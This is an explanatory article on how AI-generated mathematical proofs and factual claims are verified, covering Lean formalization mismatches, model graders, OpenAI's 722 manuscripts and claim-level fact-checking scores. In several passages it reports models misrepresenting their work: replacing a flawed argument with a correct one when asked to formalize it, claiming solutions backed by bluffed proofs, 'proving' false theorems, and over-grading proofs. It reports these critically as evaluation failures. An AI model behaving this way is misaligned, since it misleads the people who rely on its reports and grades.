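In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, Aristotle needed about six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power used at most once. In the version that Aristotle solved, 1 counts as a power of each base, so the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. By Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of entries if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by more than one. The list for 3, 4 and 7 meets this condition, so the answer follows quickly. A harder version excludes small powers such as 1.

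Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said that Aristotle had solved the easier version, which he compared in difficulty to a competition problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, but the mathematician Terence Tao traced the weakness to Erdős himself, who discussed the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. That omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. The Lean statement came from the Formal Conjectures repository, whose maintainers acknowledge a separate error, an unintended extra hypothesis, but report that Aristotle's proof did not use it. On this evidence, Aristotle proved the problem as Erdős stated it in two papers, though probably not the one he intended. An easy proof of an old open problem is a good reason to reread the statement, since nobody seems to have noticed the missing hypothesis here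 until a machine found such a proof.

### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

A dispute about OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, also depends on what the formal theorem says. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous quantum theory and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has positive mass. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI left the release of the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they first "would like to be convinced that it is correct". The committee later released the Lean code with its own validation and assessment, but withheld the written proof.

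Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected that this is not the kind of existence the prize requires. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness alone. A compactness argument shows that some of a series of ever finer approximations converge to a limit, but not what properties the limit has. For example, every sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that converges, but knowing this isn't enough to identify the limit. Jaffe and Witten therefore also require a proof that the limit has the right properties, such as the mass gap. According to Woit, OpenAI has not proved this or anything comparable.

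The committee's stated concern was whether the proof is correct. Woit's objection would stand even if it is, because he disputes what the theorem establishes. If he describes the theorem accurately, a grader could accept the formal statement but should still reject the claim that OpenAI has solved the existence part of the prize problem.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of viscous fluids. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and Lean code to show that a smooth flow, driven by a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. There is good reason to think the formal statement is faithful. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the statement from that repository and changed only technical details such as notation and imports, and the result covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize description. A formal proof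 had also confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture against a statement already in the repository. People wrote both statements before anyone had a proof, so no prover could adapt them to what it could prove.

Whether the formal proof follows the paper is a separate matter. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a simple example how the two can come apart. The claim is that

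$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors p as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and says that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) = 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, with code that compiles. The model found the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a correct Lean proof. If a grader had taken Lean's acceptance as approval of the original argument, the grader would have accepted a false factorization.

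The model had an incentive to repair faulty arguments and replace sound ones, because either counts as success if the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. Lean's kernel cannot distinguish a faithful proof from an altered one, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) identifies this rule as the obstacle to using the kernel to check faithfulness.

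Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof itself. One concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The operator N differentiates in the direction (√2 − 1, 1), and the lemma bounds the solution φ of the equation Nφ = F, written $N^{-1}F$:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

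The norm $\|\cdot\|_{C^r}$ is the largest absolute value taken by a function or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean proof uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so its bound is weaker.

The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because its method is different. Both arguments split F into waves with frequencies $k=(k_1,k_2)$. Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a multiple of $(\sqrt2-1)k_1+k_2$, which can be as small as a constant divided by the size of k. The paper uses four derivatives to offset this division and leave a sum of $(1+|k|)^{-3}$ over all frequencies, which is finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary theorem built around a sum of fourth powers, which requires the extra derivative.

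The paper's bound is nevertheless correct. Multiplying the divisor by $k_2-k_1-\sqrt2\,k_1$ gives the integer $(k_2-k_1)^2-2k_1^2$. For nonzero $k$, this integer is not zero because $\sqrt2$ is irrational, so its absolute value is at least 1. The multiplier is at most a constant times the size of $k$ in absolute value, so the divisor is at least a constant divided by that size in absolute value, as the paper's argument requires. A reader can trust the four-derivative bound because of this calculation, which Lean did not check.

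The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version has an extra term that depends on how steeply the velocity varies, and its proof is substantially different. The paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators instead. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

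Hindustan Times reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and he does not claim in his paper that OpenAI's written argument is wrong. The two sides are therefore close. The formal theorem stands, but referees need to check the written argument as they would any other.

Bastounis and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one. If the theorem were false, the written proof would have to contain an error, and Lean has shown that the theorem is true. But as the cubic shows, a true theorem can have an invalid proof. Other mathematicians may also want to use a lemma from the paper, and Lean certifies only the lemmas whose formal versions match the written ones.

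### Does undecidability rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in general, because this is harder than deciding whether a given program ever stops (the halting problem). They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook's author picks the polynomial p with number e and defines n as the least natural number for which $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$ has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$.

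The algebra is trivial, but r has a value only if such an n exists. According to the paper, a faithful translator should translate the remark if n exists and refuse if it does not. The proof that no algorithm can always decide this goes as follows:

1. By a strengthened form of the theorem that Matiyasevich completed in 1970, nine unknowns are enough to encode any computer program in a polynomial. The equation for n then has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n.
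2. So n exists exactly when the program fails to halt on some input.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with access to a perfect answer to the halting problem.

With more elaborate definitions, the authors make the problem harder still, without limit.

The theorem is sound, but it is a worst-case result. It shows that no single method gives the right answer for every e, not that any definition in an actual textbook is hard to check. Authors who write "the least n such that" usually know, or can prove, that one exists. If no human can decide all these cases either, the same argument would show that human translators cannot be trusted. The theorem also does not apply to a translator that can answer "I could not establish that n exists", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system would have to acknowledge such cases.

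There is a stronger reply. A translator does not have to know whether a sentence is true. "There are only finitely many primes" has a faithful Lean translation, which is false. The textbook remark can be read as claiming that n exists and that the equation holds for it:

$$\exists n\ \Bigl[\,n\text{ is the least number with no solution, and }(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1\text{ for }r=\tfrac{1}{n+1}\Bigr]$$

A program can write this down for every e without deciding anything, and the result is true if n exists and false otherwise. Some philosophers hold that a sentence about something nonexistent is neither true nor false. On their view this translation is not exact, but it still makes the hidden assumption visible. Whether the statement is true remains undecidable, which is the limit Turing had already found.

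The example does show how a translation can go wrong in practice. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. With the polynomial $x_1+x_2-n$, every n has the solution (n, 0), so the number in the definition does not exist. Lean code that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1 and then proves the equation without an error. How often real translations contain mistakes like this has to be measured, since it does not follow from undecidability.

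### How well the remedies work

Of the remedies, searching for counterexamples gives the clearest result. If a program finds a counterexample to a formal statement, Lean can confirm that the statement is false, and someone can look for the cause. The audit of five benchmarks found 79 counterexamples this way. The Formal Conjectures team regularly runs provers on its repository to look for both proofs and disproofs, and finds that the results mainly reveal misformalizations. A counterexample search would catch the false version of the extreme value theorem but not the trivial one. It can also miss false statements. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof ran repeatedly on 100 statements from the repository and disproved none, although a later audit judged four of them unprovable as stated.

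In back-translation, a model translates the formal statement back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. Bastounis and colleagues object that the English version may itself be unfaithful, so the same problem arises in the new translation. Back-translation can still catch many errors, as can a model that compares the formal statement directly with the original sentence. Mohammad and Sheikh tested both methods on statements they had altered by fixed rules.

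They also tested their own method, in which a model derives consequences from the English sentence, chosen to expose typical mistakes such as a dropped condition, and a prover checks whether those consequences follow from the formal statement. The last column of the table was calculated with Bayes' rule for a model whose translations are unfaithful 19.4% of the time, the rate Mohammad and Sheikh observed in one system.

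| Check on the translation | Unfaithful statements caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Faithful, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well-formed | 11% | 1.1 | 82% |
| A prover can prove it | 41% | 1.6 | 87% |
| Back-translation | 59% | 2.4 | 91% |
| A language model's verdict | 63% | 2.6 | 92% |
| Derived consequences | 90% | 9.3 | 97% |

(Each check rejected 2% or 3% of faithful statements.)

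The ranking is plausible, but the figures come from a workshop paper and are based mostly on artificial errors. The statement counts in the paper's table also add up to 2,132, while the total given in the text is 2,183. On 384 translations by a model, agreement between two experts was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement with the experts was 0.77 for the consequence method and 0.58 for the language model.

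Mohammad and Sheikh understate one error that the method missed. The informal claim was that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if such a map sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same one. The formal version replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this as a difference of convention, but it makes the statement false. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b respects addition and sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A separate comparison of types did flag the mismatch.

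Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness in terms of proofs that two formal statements are equivalent. But any two theorems are provably equivalent, because someone who has proofs of both can derive either from the other, so their definition makes the trivial version of the extreme value theorem equivalent to the real one. Their method can distinguish the two only when its prover, which has 30 seconds per query, fails to prove the theorem outright. An equivalence proof is more informative for an open problem, where nobody can prove either statement by itself. If two people formalize the problem independently and their versions are proved equivalent in Lean, an error would have to affect both.

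Expert review is the most trusted remedy, but it also misses errors. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and more than a third of the repository consists of small test statements and basic facts that help check its definitions. The audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the intended claim but were no easier to prove, and four were unprovable. Only three were weaker than intended, the kind of error that lets a proof pass without establishing the claim.

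Review by models alone has done much worse in at least one large project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library of about 500,000 lines, and it relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who read parts of the library. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry section, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly what Mathlib already contained. Their remarks do not give an error rate for the whole library.

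Closer supervision is slow. For *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) spent about 500 hours producing 30,000 lines of Lean about statistical learning theory. People planned the proofs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and the work exposed assumptions that standard textbooks leave out. Even so, one of the Lean theorems requires a certain function to be integrable, and the prose version beside it does not mention this condition.

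None of these checks on statements shows that a formal proof follows a written one. For that, someone has to compare the steps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* tries this with Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side, AB, is longer than the other, AC, and marks a point D on AB so that DB equals AC. Triangle DBC would then be equal to triangle ABC, although DBC is only part of ABC. A faithful Lean proof has to construct D and use each earlier proposition where Euclid does. It also has to cover the case where AC is longer, which Euclid leaves to symmetry. Lean checks that the steps are valid, and human experts judge whether each formal step means the same as Euclid's.

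## Grading written proofs that no machine has checked

AI systems write most of their proofs in ordinary prose, with no formal version, so a grader has to judge the written argument. Checking only the answer can mislead the grader. Suppose a model has to find the largest possible value of xy, where x and y are nonnegative numbers that add up to 10. It writes: "The problem treats x and y alike, so the product is largest when they are equal. Then x = y = 5, and xy = 25."

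The answer is right, and any program that compares it with a correct key will accept it. The argument is invalid. Applied to $x^2+y^2$, the same reasoning gives a largest value of 50, but x = 10 and y = 0 give 100. A valid proof writes the product as

$$xy = x(10-x) = 25-(x-5)^2,$$

which is never more than 25 and equals 25 at x = 5.

A grader who needs only the numerical answer can safely overlook a bad argument. In research, though, the task is usually to prove a given statement that nobody yet knows to be true, so the grader has only the argument to assess.

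### Rubrics and contest scores

Mathematical olympiads score each solution from 0 to 7 with a rubric, a list of the steps that earn points. For the problem above, a rubric might give one point for noticing that 5 × 5 = 25 and six for proving that no other product is larger. The symmetry argument would earn 1 out of 7. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), team leaders read their own contestants' scripts and propose scores, which need the agreement of coordinators from the host country.

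A proof is either valid or invalid, while a rubric score measures how much of a valid proof a solution contains. An average score of 50% could mean that half of the proofs are complete or that all of them stop halfway.

In early 2025, models that did well on contests with numerical answers did very badly on proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA olympiad just after the contest, before any solutions could have entered the training data. People with olympiad experience graded the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model scored below 5%, though the models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. They commonly noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted without proof that it always holds, a method that often gives the right numerical answer.

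Scores rose within months, and in July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced 35 points out of 42 on the IMO problems. The IMO's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's in an internal test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. DeepSeek later claimed a gold-medal score on the same problems for DeepSeekMath-V2, based on its own evaluation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had expanded its internal tests because, by OpenAI's own assessment, its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks.

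In February 2026, First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had encrypted their solutions, offered a small test of how far a company's own grading can be trusted. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. It had consulted experts and at first believed that six of its ten proofs were probably right, but it soon gave up on one of them, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* counted five. If those five are right and the other five wrong, OpenAI's review accepted one of the five wrong proofs, a false-acceptance rate of 20% on a tiny sample. Other entrants had similar trouble. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the problems' authors released their own.

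### How a model grades a proof

Expert graders are scarce. In June 2025, Terence Tao said of the long proofs that a training run would produce that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". Developers therefore use language models as graders.

The simplest method is to show a model the problem and the proof and ask for a score. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tried this with two models on the USA olympiad solutions in their study, and the models awarded up to 20 times as many points as the human graders.

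Models grade proofs more accurately when they have more information. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, gave a strong model a reference solution and a rubric and combined its scores from several runs. The combined scores differed from the experts' scores by an average of 0.93 points out of 7. They also had the grader pick the best of 16 proofs of each problem. By the experts' scores, its picks averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a model that only judged proofs right or wrong, and 4.62 when the experts' scores determined the choice. However, a grader with a reference solution may mark down a valid proof that takes a different approach, and open problems have no reference solution.

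Published figures for agreement with experts can overstate how well an automatic grader judges individual proofs. Google DeepMind's automatic grader for olympiad proofs had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with human graders on two sets of problems, but these compare average scores for whole AI systems, in which errors on individual proofs can cancel out. The *Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of about 5,000 proofs with human verdicts, found that the best model judge agreed with people on about 85% of individual proofs, while people agreed with each other on about 90%.

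A judge's overall agreement with the correct grades does not determine its false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong proofs it passes. If 60 of 100 proofs are wrong and the judge misgrades 15 of the 100, its false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0% to 25% (15 of 60). Graders who want to rely on a pass need that rate separately, but many papers report only overall accuracy.

### Checking the alleged errors

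A model grader can also report errors that do not exist. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) includes a second model to catch this. The first model, the verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The second model checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. To label new proofs without human graders, DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on each proof, has the second model review every reading that reports a fault, and marks the proof down if the second model confirms enough of those readings.

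The second model, which checks the errors that verifiers report, makes a strict grading rule practical. Suppose a system takes 64 readings of each proof and fails the proof if any reading reports an error. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of reporting an error in a correct proof, only about 0.1% of correct proofs will pass. If the second model dismisses 99% of those false reports, about 94% will pass. The second model cannot find an error that every verifier missed.

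DeepSeek reports that training with the second model raised the quality of the verifier's fault-finding from 0.85 to 0.96 but did not change its accuracy at predicting the proof's score. The second model itself supplied the quality ratings, so the gain shows only that the verifier learned to give reasons that another model rates highly.

### Testing single steps in Lean

Lean can help with a written proof even when nobody has formalized the whole argument. As with the cubic, a Lean proof of the final result would be the wrong test, because a prover could show that xy ≤ 25 without using the symmetry argument. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe a system that tests individual steps instead:

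1. A language model splits the proof into small transitions. For each one it records which assumptions are available and what remains to be proved.
2. The model gives every transition a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system picks the earliest one that scores above 0.6, along with a few that come before it.
3. The model states what each selected transition needs in order to be valid. For a division into cases, the cases must cover every possibility. For the symmetry argument, every expression that treats x and y alike would have to be largest when x = y.
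4. The model translates this statement into Lean and scores how faithful the translation is. Purely numerical claims go to a computer algebra program.
5. The system marks the statement as passed, refuted or inconclusive, and combines these results to name the first wrong step in the original proof.

The faithfulness score is

$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{prem}}\times S_{\text{conc}}}\times S_{\text{hol}},$$

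where the three parts measure how well the translation preserves the assumptions, the conclusion and the meaning as a whole. Because the formula multiplies them, a translation that keeps every assumption but loses the conclusion gets 0. With a plain average it could still get a fairly high score.

Wang and colleagues count a verdict as exact if it accepts a valid proof or identifies the first wrong step of an invalid one. On 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, their system, using GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, was exact on 81.43%, compared with 72.29% for GPT-5.4 judging directly, a difference of 32 problems. On 200 university-level problems, the system was exact on 84.5% and GPT-5.4 alone on 75.0%, a difference of 19. The remaining errors include more than false acceptances, because rejecting an invalid proof but identifying the wrong step also counts as an error.

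Lean makes the verdict on a tested step more reliable, but a language model still chooses which steps to test and judges whether the translations are faithful. If the model finds nothing suspicious in the symmetry argument, Lean may never check that argument. The model was usually confident about where to look, with more than 80% of the suspicion scores below 0.2 or above 0.8, but it could still be wrong.

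### Errors that graders share

Repeated votes help less than one might expect because some errors are much harder to detect than others. Suppose that, of 100 wrong proofs, 80 have a plain error that a model misses in 10% of readings and 20 have a subtle one that it misses in 90%. If the model reads each proof once, it accepts 26 of them on average. If a proof must pass all five of five readings, the model rejects nearly all the proofs with plain errors but still accepts about 12 with subtle ones. If every reading had an independent 26% chance of missing any error, it would accept only about 0.1 of the 100 proofs on average.

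A different model may catch what the first one misses, but models also share mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found with their ten model judges. Their results do not come from research proofs, where shared errors are harder to measure because few proofs have a reliable verdict to check against.

The evidence from research-style work is thin, but it suggests that having another developer's model try to refute claims is useful. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on an open problem in economic theory, how to use prices to discourage grade inflation. In one run, an OpenAI model had instructions to refute Claude's claims. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that the scheme's payments would balance. When Koren ran Claude alone, the result looked the most finished of all but had received the least checking. Koren acknowledges that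 this was one problem with one pair of models.

Two of Koren's runs produced the same unexpected formula, though neither had access to the other's output, and Koren takes this as a reason for more confidence in it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mathematics in both runs.

Models can also accept false claims too readily. Koren cites BrokenMath, a benchmark that gives models false theorems to prove, on which the strongest model tested produced "proofs" about 29% of the time. That figure measures how models behave as provers, not how often graders accept false proofs, but Koren also cites QEDBench, in which some model judges gave nearly perfect scores to plainly false derivations. If a prover invents an algebraic fact that sounds right to models in general, a second model grading the proof may well accept it.

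### What human referees establish

Journals have long relied on experts to check new proofs. A referee has no rubric and normally no reference solution, and decides how closely to read each part. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, notes in Information Age (2026) that a long technical paper can take years to review.

Mathematicians sometimes accept a wrong proof of a true theorem. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later, and a correct proof did not appear until 1976. Refereeing can also catch mistakes. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 to great acclaim, but a reviewer then found a serious gap, which took Wiles about another year to repair.

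Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. He submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which assigned 12 referees. They found no fatal error but could not certify the proof. The editor Robert MacPherson wrote to Hales that "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

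The referees' 99% certainty expressed their confidence, but no one had measured how often proofs that earn such confidence turn out to be wrong. The later project to formalize the proof showed that the referees were right about the theorem but had missed errors in the written proof. Hales and colleagues published a list of these errors during that work and were able to repair them all.

Mathematicians are often collectively confident in a proof that no one reader fully understands. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only one part. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects that even some well-known, closely studied proofs have problems.

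### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub, far more than mathematicians could read and referee. The manuscripts are in 372 groups of related results and include claimed proofs of the unique games conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and the average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing.

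Infobae reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, which leaves about 58% without them. Lee gives the number with proofs as 300, which is 42% of 722, so the two figures probably agree.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. One concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes to the 14 revised manuscripts as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one outdated citation. Lee describes some of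 these revisions more severely, as responses to mistakes that had invalidated results.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. The difference matters for judging the rest of the collection, because if OpenAI's audit found the error within a day, the company could have found it before publishing.

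OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it makes a correction, so readers can at least see what changed. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but advice on release does not establish that the proofs are valid. Engadget describes the group as having confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings.

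Many of the papers are hard to read. A senior colleague of Lee's tried the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Three weeks later, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London were still complaining about nearly impenetrable papers from AI companies, Hindustan Times reported.

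It used to be reasonable to reject a paper for being unreadable. Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians were also terrible mathematical writers, who emphasised the wrong things, and that "AI has broken that signal". A model can write a fluent and confident argument for a false theorem, so polish is now weak evidence that a proof is valid. The October manuscripts suggest that bad writing may also be weak evidence that a proof is invalid. An editor who rejected all the badly written ones would probably reject many correct proofs.

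Asking another model does not settle whether a proof is correct. When Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. Without an independent verdict on the proof, nobody can tell whether the weaker model found a real error or rejected the claim because it seemed too good to be true.

### How many of the results are right

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later kept the public log of checks on the Riemann proof, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also expected some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was mainly concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. The history of refereeing supports his view that flawed proofs can be fixed, since Wiles and Hales both repaired theirs, though Kempe's mistake took about a century to repair.

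In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi adds that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would already have found many more if the model's checking were poor. The published summaries of its reasoning also show that it spent much of its effort on verification. But the strength of the evidence from the lack of further reported errors depends on how many people had read the proofs closely. If each wrong manuscript had a 2% chance of being exposed in the first few days, fifty wrong manuscripts would have led to one discovery on average, which matches the single error behind the three withdrawals. The argument will get stronger as more experts work through the proofs without finding faults.

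The Lean proofs are good evidence for the results they cover, provided the formal statements are faithful, but they do not show that the other results are equally reliable. An attempt to formalize a manuscript with a fatal error will probably fail, so the wrong results will be concentrated among those without Lean proofs. If 5% of all the results were wrong and none of the wrong ones had a Lean proof, almost 9% of the unformalized results would be wrong.

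Coverage may also be uneven across fields. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those seven had a Lean proof. If 42% of such papers had Lean proofs, a result that low would still occur by chance about one time in seven, so this is only a hint that the results experts care about most are less likely to have Lean proofs.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread to three manuscripts, and told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company had come closer to this in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped to formalize the proofs in that paper and took responsibility for their correctness. Releasing everything at once gave experts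 earlier access to results that may well be right, but left much of the checking to them. Assigning two referees to each of the roughly 420 remaining manuscripts without a Lean proof would require about 840 reports.

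## Checking factual claims against sources

A referee can find an error in a proof by reading it closely, but close reading seldom exposes a false statement of fact. Nothing in the sentence "George Harrison died in London" shows that he died in Los Angeles. The grader has to look for a source, and the verdict then depends on the source as well as the claim.

### From a long answer to a score

An answer of a few hundred words can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not. Their score is the percentage of single claims in a text that a chosen source supports. SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks the claims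 against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. Later methods mostly keep the same procedure:

1. A language model splits the text into single claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone, for example by replacing "it" with the title of an album.
3. A program searches for evidence, either in a fixed collection or on the web.
4. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and marks it supported, contradicted or undecided.
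5. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims.

Here is a three-sentence biography to grade:

> George Harrison was born in Liverpool in 1943. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in 1968, and he wrote most of it at night. He died in London in 2001.

The passage about George Harrison contains seven claims. Sources support his place and year of birth, the year of his death, and the claims that *Wonderwall Music* was his first solo album and came out in 1968. They contradict the stated place of death. Suppose no search finds anything about the time of day he wrote the album, leaving that claim undecided. The score is then 5 out of 7 (71%), or 5 out of 6 (83%) if the grader drops the undecided claim.

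The grader could also split the text differently:

| Unit | Units | Supported | Score | Score without undecided units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Clauses | 4 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Single claims | 7 | 5 | 71% | 83% |
| Single claims and three trivial ones | 10 | 8 | 80% | 89% |

(The trivial claims are that *Wonderwall Music* is an album, that Harrison made a solo album and that he is dead.)

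The same text checked against the same evidence scores from 33% to 89% depending on how graders split the text into units and count them, so two scores are comparable only if the graders did both in the same way. *DecMetrics* (2025) cites earlier work that found this sensitivity in real fact-checking systems. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very large nor very small units are ideal, because a large unit mixes true and false claims and a small one loses the context that gave it meaning.

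Dropping undecided claims favours a model that pads its answers with details nobody can check, while counting them as failures penalises true claims about obscure subjects. Recent systems tend to choose the stricter rule. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, labels unverifiable, irrelevant and non-factual claims separately but gives credit only for supported ones. The choice can change scores considerably. Min and colleagues gave the search engine PerplexityAI a score of 71.5%, counting claims irrelevant to the subject as failures. By their figures, excluding those claims would raise the score to about 85%.

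These scores ignore omissions. A biography that stated only Harrison's year of birth would get 100%. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares each answer with a list of facts that a good answer should include. Some of these lists are compiled from the answers of four language models, so they would leave out any important fact that all four omitted.

### Errors in splitting and searching

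Liu and colleagues had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from model answers. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. In one answer, a model described what would happen to the price of gold if nobody wanted gold jewellery any more. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more but left out the condition, so searching for evidence on that claim tests something the model didn't say.

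Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. Take the sentence "Harrison made *Wonderwall Music* because the Beatles had split up." He did make the album and the Beatles did split up, so both claims pass. But the group split up in 1970, two years after the album came out, so the error is in the word "because", which neither claim includes. Liu and colleagues found that splitting lost about one causal or temporal relation per answer on average. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) judges a splitter by whether it preserves such relations and whether a reference could settle each claim it produces. A reference could settle a claim about Tesla's revenue in one quarter, but not "Tesla is very successful".

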